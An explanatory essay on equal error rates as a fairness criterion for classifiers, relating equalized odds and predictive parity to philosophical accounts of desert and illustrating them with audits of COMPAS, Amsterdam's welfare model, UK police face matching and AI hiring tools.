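# Equal error rates across groups and the equal treatment of equally deserving people

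## What the criteria measure and what desert means

Equality of error rates is a fairness requirement for classifiers, which sort people into two classes by predicting some fact about them. For example, a bank predicts which applicants will repay a loan, and a pretrial service predicts which defendants the police will arrest again after release. The requirement is that, among people with the same true outcome, the predictions must be wrong equally often in every protected group. A protected group is one whose members share a trait, such as race or sex, that should not by itself decide how anyone is treated. Test psychologists wrote down most versions of this idea in the 1970s. Computer scientists revived them in the 2010s, and the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, made them famous.

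The appeal of requiring equal error rates across groups is partly moral. If two people deserve the same treatment, it seems wrong for one to run a higher risk of missing it because of race. The main question is whether unequal error rates show that a procedure treats equally deserving people unequally. Answering it requires both statistics and an account of what it means to deserve something.

### The confusion table

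Let Y be the outcome the classifier is meant to predict, as someone later records it, with Y = 1 if the outcome occurs and Y = 0 if it does not. Let A be a person's protected group and D the decision. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. Most classifiers first compute a score S, between 0 and 1, that estimates the probability that Y = 1. They then set D = 1 if the score is at or above a threshold and D = 0 if it is below. The possible combinations of Y and D form the four cells of a confusion table.

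Suppose a firm fills jobs from two groups of 100 applicants each. In group A, 50 applicants are qualified; in group B, 20 are. The firm's classifier produces these results:

| | Qualified (Y = 1) | Unqualified (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (D = 1) | True positives: 40 in A, 16 in B | False positives: 10 in A, 16 in B |
| Rejected (D = 0) | False negatives: 10 in A, 4 in B | True negatives: 40 in A, 64 in B |

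The false-negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the classifier rejects. That is 10 of 50 in A and 4 of 20 in B, so 20% in both. The false-positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it accepts: 10 of 50 in A and 16 of 80 in B, again 20% in both. A qualified applicant has four chances in five of getting the job whichever group they come from, even though the firm accepts 50 people from A and only 32 from B. (The example grants the firm something no real employer has, namely knowledge of how the rejected applicants would have done.)

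The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false-positive rate as the share of mistakes among the people whom the algorithm predicts to have the trait. That share is usually called the false discovery rate. Its denominator is different from that of the false-positive rate, so the two can differ widely. In group B, the false discovery rate is 16 of 32, or 50%, while the false-positive rate is 20%.

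Overall accuracy cannot replace the two error rates either. If the classifier rejected 20 of the qualified applicants in A and accepted none of the unqualified, it would still classify 80 people in 100 correctly, but its false-negative rate would double to 40% and its false-positive rate would fall to zero.

"Positive" only means D = 1, which may be good or bad for the person concerned. In hiring it is a benefit, so the false negatives have a grievance. In pretrial detention, the usual coding is Y = 1 for rearrest and D = 1 for jail, so the false positives have a grievance, because they are jailed although they would not have been rearrested. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Relative notions of fairness* that the two errors differ morally in most settings, because unjustly denying someone freedom or opportunity matters more than undue leniency. Which error is more serious depends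 on the coding, so each example below names the treatment at stake.

### Criteria that start from the outcome

Equalized odds requires both error rates to be the same in every group. In symbols, for any two groups a and b,

P(D = 1 ∣ Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 ∣ Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The name comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which states the criterion as conditional independence of the decision D and the group A given the outcome Y. Once someone knows a person's outcome, learning the person's group does not help them guess the decision. The decision may still vary with group membership, but only to the extent that the outcome does. The applicant classifier meets this standard.

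Equal opportunity, in the statistical sense, keeps half of the requirement. It covers only people who have the favourable outcome, and requires that the procedure select them at the same rate in every group. For the job applicants this means

P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = b),

which is the same thing as equal false-negative rates. Hardt and colleagues give the case of lending, where people who will repay should have an equal chance of a loan, and the criterion places no condition on the treatment of those who will default.

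One can also require only that false-positive rates be equal, P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A = b). For detention, this is the natural counterpart of equal opportunity, because the favourable outcome is avoiding rearrest (Y = 0) and the desirable decision is release (D = 0). *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the perspective of the "innocent" defendant. Specialists also confuse the coding. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) uses the name "equal opportunity" for the equation with Y = 0, but the original definition uses Y = 1, the advantaged outcome.

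A court or a bank may see a score and not just a yes or no, so the criteria also have versions for scores. Balance for the positive class requires that people with Y = 1 have the same average score in every group: E(S ∣ Y = 1, A = a) = E(S ∣ Y = 1, A = b). Balance for the negative class requires the same for people with Y = 0. If the score can only be 0 or 1, its average is the share of 1s, so these two conditions reduce to equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates, as Mitchell and colleagues point out.

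When scores can take more than two values, unqualified people in two groups can have the same average score but different false-positive rates. For example, if two unqualified people in group A both score 0.4 and two in group B score 0.1 and 0.7, the average is 0.4 in both groups. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts neither person in A and one of the two in B, so the false-positive rates are 0% and 50%. Hardt and colleagues use a stronger condition for scores, which requires the whole distribution of S to be independent of group given Y. Applying any single threshold to both groups then yields equalized odds.

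All of these rates are subject to sampling noise. Had the classifier rejected one more qualified person in group B, the false-negative rate there would have been 25% and the example would have failed the test. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, states every criterion in terms of expected percentages because a procedure's actual frequencies can turn out equal or unequal by luck.

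### Criteria that start from the prediction

The rival family reverses the order of conditioning. It takes people with the same score, or the same decision, and compares their outcomes.

Calibration within groups requires P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, A = a) = s for every score s and every group a. Among people with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% should have the outcome in both A and B. Predictive parity is the corresponding criterion for decisions. It requires P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, A = a) to be the same in every group, so that a positive classification is correct equally often. The applicant classifier fails this criterion because 40 of the 50 people it accepts from A are qualified (80%), but only 16 of the 32 it accepts from B are (50%). There are proofs of when predictive parity must conflict with equal error rates, as it does here.

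The motive for this family is evidential, in that a score of 0.3 should be as good a reason to expect the outcome in one group as in another. Hedden takes this to be the thought behind both calibration and predictive parity. Mitchell and colleagues connect the difference between the families to a difference in standpoint. Judges and lenders know the score but not the outcome when deciding, so it makes sense for them to group people by score. The people they decide about are more likely to compare themselves with others who behaved as they did.

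Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose a firm gives every applicant in group A a score of 0.5 and every applicant in group B a score of 0.2, and these scores match the groups' base rates. The scores are calibrated within each group, but they don't help the firm distinguish between applicants in the same group. For reasons like this, Barocas and colleagues call calibration a sanity check. Equalized odds can also be satisfied by an uninformative classifier, such as one that accepts people by coin flip and so has the same error rates in every group.

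Writers on the subject often appeal to the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the maxim fits both families of criteria, because it does not specify whether people count as alike when they have the same outcome or when they have the same score.

The literature has several names for nearly everything above. The following table draws on the catalogues by Hedden and by Mitchell and colleagues.

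| Criterion | Quantity that must be equal across groups | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0) and P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1) | Separation; error rate balance; conditional procedure accuracy equality |
| Equal opportunity (benefit, Y = 1 favourable) | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1) | Equality of true-positive rates; equality of false-negative rates |
| Equality of false-positive rates | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0) | Predictive equality; equality of true-negative rates |
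| Balance for the positive or negative class | E(S ∣ Y = 1) or E(S ∣ Y = 0) | Equality of "generalized" false-negative or false-positive rates |
| Calibration within groups | P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s), which must also equal s | Closely related to sufficiency, which drops the "equal s" |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1) | Equality of positive predictive value; what an outcome test checks |

### Where the criteria came from

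After the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 put employment and admissions tests under scrutiny, psychometricians began to look for a mathematical definition of a biased test. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this history. In 1966, T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased against a group if the common prediction line consistently predicts too high or too low for its members. Critics objected that a test can be unbiased by this definition and still have different rates of false positives and false negatives across groups when their base rates differ.

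Robert Thorndike proposed an alternative in 1971, that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. The applicant classifier fails this test, since the ratio is 50 to 50 in A and 32 to 20 in B. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true-positive rates, which is the same criterion as equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without endorsing it. *Bias in Selection*, a research report from the American testing organisation ACT, already uses the later term, recommending a model of "equal opportunity for potentially successful applicants". In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick set out the requirement that both error rates be equal across groups. They did not recommend it, partly because they believed it could hold only where base rates were equal. Hutchinson and Mitchell note the flaw in that reasoning, and the applicant example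 shows it, since both error rates there are equal even though the base rates are 50% and 20%.

Also in 1976, John Hunter and Frank Schmidt brought ethical theory into the discussion by relating the competing definitions to individualism and proportional representation. They argued that each definition reflects a system of values, and that statistics cannot be used to settle which values are right. Work on quantitative definitions of test fairness more or less stopped after that year. In 2001, Cole described the results as disappointing because no agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair had emerged.

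Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity, which requires a procedure to select the same share of every group regardless of outcomes. A firm could satisfy demographic parity by choosing qualified people from one group and random people from the other. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ. A flawless system would accept 50 applicants from A and 20 from B, which violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds, because every error rate is zero. Better prediction therefore makes equalized odds easier to satisfy, and Hardt and colleagues hoped the criterion would encourage firms to gather better information about groups they predict badly. They also gave a method for adjusting an existing classifier to satisfy equalized odds.

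None of this uses the word "deserve". The 1970s writers referred to potential success, and the computer scientists referred to a target variable. Reading the criteria as being about what people deserve requires a further assumption.

### Desert

A claim of desert relates a person, a treatment and a basis, which is the fact about the person that makes them deserve the treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* collects the standard examples, which come from Joel Feinberg's 1970 essay on the subject. A student deserves a high grade for having written a good paper, and the victim of an industrial accident may deserve compensation from a negligent employer. A claim may also specify who owes the treatment and when it is due. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Desert*, little in ethics depends on how many terms the relation has. Most disputes about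 desert concern the basis.

Entitlement resembles desert but depends on rules that some institution has in force. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a grandfather leaves his fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor and caring one. The vicious grandchild is entitled to the money but does not deserve it. A person can also deserve something without being entitled to it. An athlete who has trained for years deserves a chance to compete, but if the organisers cancel the event, no rule entitles her to one. Similarly, if a firm promises a job to everyone who scores above 0.6, an unqualified applicant who scores 0.7 is entitled to the job, whether or not the applicant deserves it.

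Need is harder to separate from desert. One applicant may need a job more than another without having done anything to deserve it more, and in that sense need and desert are different. Yet it also sounds right to say that an abandoned, sick child deserves care, and the only basis for that is the child's need. The encyclopedia describes an employee who works hard, produces a lot, is loyal, and has extra expenses because of illness in the family. People may agree that this employee deserves a raise but disagree completely about which of those facts is the reason.

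Barocas and colleagues also distinguish desert from merit. They use "merit" to mean whatever advances the goals of the institution handing out the opportunity. Desert depends on how well people have done on the dimensions on which they could reasonably expect to be judged. A woman who plans to have children may be more likely to take leave, so an employer who cares only about uninterrupted service will consider her to have less merit. But if she has cultivated the same skills as the other applicants, she deserves the job as much as they do. The distinction matters for classifiers because the outcome in the data is normally one that the institution chose for its own purposes.

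People who agree that a job should go to the deserving may still disagree about whether desert depends on effort or performance, the two bases that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as common. An outcome such as "performs well after a year" measures performance, so it does not distinguish a gifted applicant who coasts from a less gifted one who works every evening if both perform well.

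Philosophers have also proposed limits on what can serve as a basis for desert, and two of them bear on prediction. Under the responsibility principle, people can deserve something only on the basis of facts for which they are responsible. This explains why no one deserves punishment merely because punishing them would have good effects. An apparent counterexample is diners whom a restaurant poisons through negligence, who deserve compensation even though they were not responsible for being poisoned. Under the temporality principle, a person must already have the basis when they begin to deserve the treatment, so someone who will commit a crime next year does not yet deserve punishment for it. Opponents reply that this person is already someone who will commit the crime, but that is a strange thing to punish anyone for, and the principle still has wide support. Both principles count against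 the idea that a later rearrest shows what a defendant deserved at the bail hearing. They count less against basing what a job applicant deserves on skills the applicant already has on the day of the interview.

Desert can also be comparative or non-comparative. In a 1974 essay quoted in the encyclopedia's entry on algorithmic fairness, Feinberg distinguished cases in which we can work out what a person is due without looking at anyone else from cases in which we cannot. A teacher who gives a C to every paper that deserves an A wrongs each student non-comparatively, but no student can complain of being graded worse than another. If the teacher gives As only to the boys, the girls also have a comparative complaint.

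The 14 qualified applicants whom the classifier rejects don't get what they deserve, and equal error rates between groups don't change that. Each also still has an individual comparative complaint, because a qualified person in the same group did get a job. Equal rates ensure only that deserving members of one group run no greater risk of rejection than deserving members of another. A firm could achieve this by rejecting more qualified people from the better-served group, which would equalize the risk but leave more people with less than they deserve.

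### Imperfect procedures

The usual reason for settling for equal risks is that no available procedure can guarantee that deserving people get what they deserve. John Rawls called this situation imperfect procedural justice, in which there is a standard for the right result that is independent of the procedure, but no procedure is certain to reach it. Perfect procedural justice has both the independent standard and a procedure certain to meet it. Rawls's example is dividing a cake by having the person who cuts it take the last slice. In pure procedural justice there is no independent standard, and whatever comes out of a fair procedure is fair, as with the winnings from honest bets. A University of Arkansas page reproduces Rawls's definitions.

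The criminal trial is Rawls's example of an imperfect procedure. A defendant should be found guilty if and only if they committed the offence, but courts that follow every rule will still convict some innocent people through an unlucky combination of circumstances. Such a conviction is an injustice to the person convicted, even if nobody acted wrongly.

The job classifier has the same structure. There is a fact about who is qualified, and the firm wants its decisions to match it, but the firm's evidence does not allow a perfect match. Risk assessment in the courts fits this structure less well. Barocas and colleagues point out that a finding of guilt is not a prediction, because it concerns something that has either happened or not, while a rearrest would come after the judge's decision. A procedure for detaining dangerous people can be imperfect in Rawls's sense only if there is already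 some fact about each defendant that makes detention the right result.

Suppose there is such a fact, that the recorded outcome marks it, and that the decision D is itself the treatment people deserve or don't deserve on that basis, rather than just a forecast. Then P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) is the chance that a deserving member of group a gets the benefit they deserve. The false-negative rate is the share of deserving people who don't get the benefit, and the false-positive rate is the share of undeserving people who do. Under these assumptions, equalized odds and its weaker variants compare the treatment of equally deserving people in different groups.

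## Audits of systems in use

The best-known audit of error rates concerns COMPAS, software that Northpointe (now Equivant) sells to American courts. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive at the jail. The software turns the answers into separate scores, each from 1 to 10, for the risk of a new offence, of a violent offence and of missing a court date. The company labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS does not take race as an input (Long 2020, *Fairness in machine learning*).

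In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of the scores. It begins with two small thefts. A Black 18-year-old who, with a friend, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and whose only record was for juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8. A white 41-year-old who had shoplifted tools, and had already served five years for armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later the first had no new charges and the second was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. Any imperfect score will sometimes rank two people in the wrong order, so the reporters needed scores from the whole county to establish a pattern.

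### How ProPublica counted the errors

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored at the pretrial stage, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk, and matched the records to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a defendant as a recidivist if the police arrested that person for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

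Error rates require a yes-or-no prediction, and COMPAS gives a score out of ten. ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest, because Northpointe's own guide says that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. This gave the following counts for the two largest groups:

| | Low score (1–4) | Medium or high score (5–10) |
|---|---|---|
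| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a medium or high score, a false-positive rate of 44.9%. For white defendants, the rate was 23.5% (349 of 1,488). The false-negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 47.7% compared with 28.0% for Black defendants. The rearrest rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The gap in false-positive rates is about 21 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from roughly 18 to 25 points, so sampling noise is not a plausible explanation.

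The police had arrested each of the false positives once, but no court had yet convicted them of that offence, and they were not arrested again in the next two years. If a later arrest would warrant jail, they did nothing to warrant it. A false negative treats the defendant leniently, and the victims of any later crime bear the harm. However, the table counts only scores, and a judge could release someone with a 9 or hold someone with a 2. The 44.9% is therefore the chance that a Black defendant with no later arrest got a worrying score, not the chance of wrongful detention.

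Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a mistake in the data by plotting the dates when defendants were scored. ProPublica dropped people it could not follow for two years if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. That left 998 extra recidivists in the file. Removing them lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, so the 51% and 39% above are probably too high. The false-positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the false-negative rates barely change. The mistake therefore distorts the figures that Northpointe's defenders rely on more than it distorts ProPublica's.

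### The replies

Northpointe answered that ProPublica had used the wrong statistics. According to Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the correct statistics show that the score is equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Among people with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, which is close to predictive parity. The company attributed the gap in error rates to differences in how the two groups' scores were distributed, and called the error rates "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

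A more detailed reply came from three criminal justice researchers, who said that they were not advocating COMPAS. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed 5,278 of ProPublica's Black and white defendants using the standards by which psychologists test for bias. They compared rearrest rates at each level of risk:

| COMPAS category | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
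|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

A given score corresponds to nearly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. If anything, the remaining differences suggest that the score slightly underestimates the chance for Black defendants. Flores and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant without one. This happened 69% of the time for white defendants and 70% for Black defendants. Race added no significant predictive power to a regression that already included the score.

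Their objection to the error rates is weaker. They complained that ProPublica had reduced a three-level scale to two levels and had tried only one way of doing so. Their own tables give results for both ways of dividing the scale, and Black defendants have the higher false-positive rate in each. When medium and high scores both count as predictions of rearrest, the rates are 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When only high scores count, the rates fall to 14% and 5%. The gap is then smaller in percentage points, but the ratio rises from about two to nearly three.

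ProPublica also reported a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with the same criminal history and later arrest record. This result has the same limitation as the error rates, because whether someone is arrested again is only a rough sign of how risky that person was beforehand. If one group has a higher average risk for reasons the regression does not capture, its members will tend to have higher scores even among people with the same later record.

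In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. This describes the disagreement fairly, but the same article mixes up the two perspectives. It says that 45% of Black "higher risk defendants" were misclassified, against 23% of white ones, but those figures are the percentages of defendants with no new arrest who had received a medium or high score. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so by that measure white defendants did slightly worse.

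Both sides accepted more or less the same table. It shows how large the gap in error rates was and how precisely the data measure it, but not what caused it. Long explains that a score that means the same thing in each group will usually produce such a gap when the groups have different rearrest rates, but this does not explain why those rates differ. Flores and colleagues say at one point that the difference reflects the behaviour of both defendants and the justice system, and at another that the scores reflect "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism". Their data support only the first statement, because an arrest is an imperfect record of offending. The table also cannot settle whether the gap is unfair, because the two sides disagree about which people to compare.

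### Amsterdam's welfare applicants

Amsterdam began designing its Smart Check model in 2019, knowing about this dispute and hoping to avoid a repeat of earlier Dutch welfare scandals. The model gave each new welfare application a risk score, and the city sent applications that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. It used 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. City staff trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of an audit of the model. Reporters designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own records and shared only totals because of data protection law.

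The first version of the model had a false-positive rate of 43.9% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 25.9% for Dutch applicants. The other rates resemble those for COMPAS as well. (The table calculates Amsterdam's false-negative rates and shares with the outcome from the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published.)

| | COMPAS, Black | COMPAS, white | Amsterdam, non-Dutch | Amsterdam, Dutch |
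|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the outcome | 51% | 39% | 60% | 47% |
| False-positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 41% | 56% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 37% | 41% | 33% | 40% |

In both cases, the group with the higher recorded rate of the outcome has more false positives and fewer false negatives, but flags on its members are slightly more likely to be correct.

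In Amsterdam, the outcome was whether an application deserved investigation, as judged by the city's own employees. The city admitted that these labels involved subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with foreign applicants, the labels would contain that bias and the error rates would not reveal it. The label also covered honest mistakes as well as fraud, and a council of benefit recipients and advocates told the city that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

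Being flagged was still a burden. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) explains that investigators could demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced, and that payments could arrive late in the meantime. An applicant who had filled in the form correctly had done nothing to warrant this. Because a flag led directly to an investigation, and the investigation was the harm, this case is closer than COMPAS to one in which the decision is itself the treatment.

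The city tried to equalize what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, rather than the false-positive rate. The share is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people in the group, including those whose applications did need investigation. It was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch applicants, a ratio of about 1.3, while the ratio of the false-positive rates was 1.7. The city's measure therefore made the gap look smaller than it was for people who had done nothing wrong. Its practical advantage is that an auditor can compute it by checking only the applications the model flags.

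To close the gap, the city reweighted its training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. On a set of recent applications that staff checked without consequences for the applicants, the two groups' shares of wrong flags became almost equal. The gap between parents and non-parents, which the city had not tried to correct, grew. The city wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than its existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

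Then the city tried the model on live applications in the summer of 2023, and the gaps reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the first version had wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at picking out applications that needed investigation. The low threshold probably explains the extra flags, according to Lighthouse Reports, but nobody has found a clear explanation for the reversal. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, few enough that chance could account for some of the reversal.

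In November 2023 the city ended the pilot and returned to relying on caseworkers. Its own tests had shown that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, so errors remained unequal after the model was dropped. As the data scientist Loek Berkers told reporters, returning to caseworkers was also a decision to use a biased process.

### Police face matching

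Face recognition provides a cleaner test because testers in a laboratory know whether two photographs show the same person. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that British police compare images of suspects with a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the search tool. The laboratory reported a false-positive identification rate, the share of searches that return a match even though the person is not in the database. Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, gives the rates as 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

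In 10,000 such searches, that comes to 4 false matches for white subjects and 550 for Black subjects. Northpointe's explanation for COMPAS does not work here. The software compares faces and does not estimate how likely anyone is to have committed a crime, so different rates of offending should not affect how often it confuses two strangers. The percentages don't show why the rates differ. The algorithm may be worse at telling some faces apart, or many similar-looking faces in the database may make a false match more likely.

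A false match harms the person whose custody photograph the search returns, presumably in most cases someone of the same ethnicity as the person in the search image. The person harmed did nothing to warrant suspicion beyond having once been in custody, perhaps without ever being convicted. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, says that the police inspectorate found custody images in the database that forces should have deleted. Inspectors also found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that some acted on matches without enough further checks, which can lead to the arrest of an innocent person when the software is wrong.

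The laboratory's figures come from a low setting of the search tool, and the setting strongly affects the results. For the live cameras that London's police use, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy notes that the laboratory's 2023 test found no statistically significant differences by race, age or sex at a threshold of 0.6 or above. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that at 0.58 and 0.56, false matches increased and affected Black subjects significantly more often. The result at 0.6 suggests that few people are at risk, but it is weaker evidence that the risk is equal, because a strict threshold leaves few errors to compare. Field trials have the same problem. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, describes one that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced a single false match, which is too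 few to calculate a difference between groups.

Police forces opposed a strict threshold. Wilding and Boffey report that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased database search after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. By December 2025 the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm, which it said had "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Yet according to Bot Mutiny, the inspectorate was still reporting in November 2026 that the algorithm wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often.

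### Hiring, where half the table is missing

A real employer learns how well the people it hires perform, but not how well the people it rejected would have performed. It can therefore check predictive parity, but it cannot calculate either error rate. The firm in the earlier example would never learn that it had rejected 10 qualified people from group A and 4 from group B. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse, and courts have a similar one because a jailed defendant has little opportunity to be arrested again.

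Auditors of hiring tools usually compare selection rates. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have a bias audit done before they screen candidates with AI. The audit divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, which requires no information about anyone's performance. American regulators have long used a similar test, the four-fifths rule, which flags a procedure if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's.

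Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, published in May 2026, is the largest study of this kind so far. It covers 4 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,700 jobs at 150 employers, all of which used the same vendor's screening tool. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each job separately and found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for jobs in which the tool recommended their group at less than four-fifths of the top rate. If it had recommended them as often as the most favoured group, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced. When the researchers pooled all the jobs, the gaps disappeared, because high rates for some jobs cancelled out low rates for others. An error rate averaged over many courts or police forces could hide gaps in the same way.

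The study shows that the tool recommended some groups less often, but not that it treated equally qualified people differently, because the data don't include how well rejected applicants would have done the job. The firm in the example has equal error rates, yet it fails the four-fifths rule because it accepts 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a ratio of 0.64.

### How much the rates matter

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on algorithmic fairness, has since come to doubt that measurements like these are very informative. His *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". Those outcomes depend on the institution using the algorithm, including whether people can appeal its decisions and whether it should be making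 them at all. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, the courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not committed, which may be unjust whatever the error rates are.

Narayanan makes a similar point about hiring. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, they have never allowed independent tests of whether the products predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same recording a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scores applicants on such details could have equal error rates across groups and still assess no one fairly.

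The cases above partly support this. A judge decides whether a COMPAS score leads to a night in jail, and the harm from a false face match depends on whether an officer checks it. In Amsterdam, a model that looked fair on earlier applications was not fair when the city used it. But these are reasons to measure errors where the decisions are made, not to ignore them. Although equal error rates can't make an unjustified practice just, it doesn't follow that unequal ones are harmless. If a city is going to investigate some innocent people, it matters to them whether their risk of investigation depends on their nationality.

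The textbook treats equality of error rates as a meaningful diagnostic, though not as a target to enforce, and Narayanan concedes that findings of bias have sometimes led to changes. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener after finding that it was biased against women, and a British police force altered a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poor neighbourhoods. Measuring errors was also useful in Amsterdam, where officials counted the mistaken flags in each group again once the model was live and found that their correction had failed.

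## Mathematical proofs of when the criteria conflict

In 2016 and 2017, several researchers proved that Northpointe's criterion, predictive parity, and ProPublica's, equal error rates, must conflict in cases like COMPAS. When base rates differ between groups, a classifier can satisfy both only in special circumstances. The proofs use little more than the confusion table.

### Predictive parity and error rates

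Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) explained the COMPAS dispute with a single equation. For a group of N people with base rate p, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of positive classifications that are correct, and FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates.

In this group, pN people have the outcome. The classifier finds a share 1 − FNR of them, so

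true positives = pN × (1 − FNR).

Of all positive classifications, a share PPV is right and a share 1 − PPV is wrong. That means there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive:

false positives = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false-positive rate divides this number by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome. N cancels, which leaves

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

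The first factor is the odds of the outcome. In the applicant example, half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified, so the odds are 1 in A and 1/4 in B. Something else in the equation has to differ as well, and the firm can only choose what:

| Held equal in both groups | What then differs |
|---|---|
| FPR 20%, FNR 20% | PPV: 80% in A, 50% in B |
| PPV 80%, FNR 20% | FPR: 20% in A, 5% in B |
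| PPV 80%, FPR 5% | FNR: 80% in A, 20% in B |

The first row is the original classifier. In the second, the firm accepts 16 of B's 20 qualified applicants and 4 of its 80 unqualified ones, so an unqualified applicant is four times as likely to be accepted in A as in B. In the third, the groups' error rates differ only for qualified applicants, and the firm rejects four in five of those in A.

The equation allows an exception to the conflict, although Chouldechova states none. If the firm never accepts an unqualified applicant, PPV is 100% and the false-positive rate is zero whatever the base rate is. Few real classifiers avoid false positives entirely, but a firm that accepted 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else would satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds. Its rejections would still mean different things, since 83% of the people it rejected in A would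 be unqualified, compared with 95% in B.

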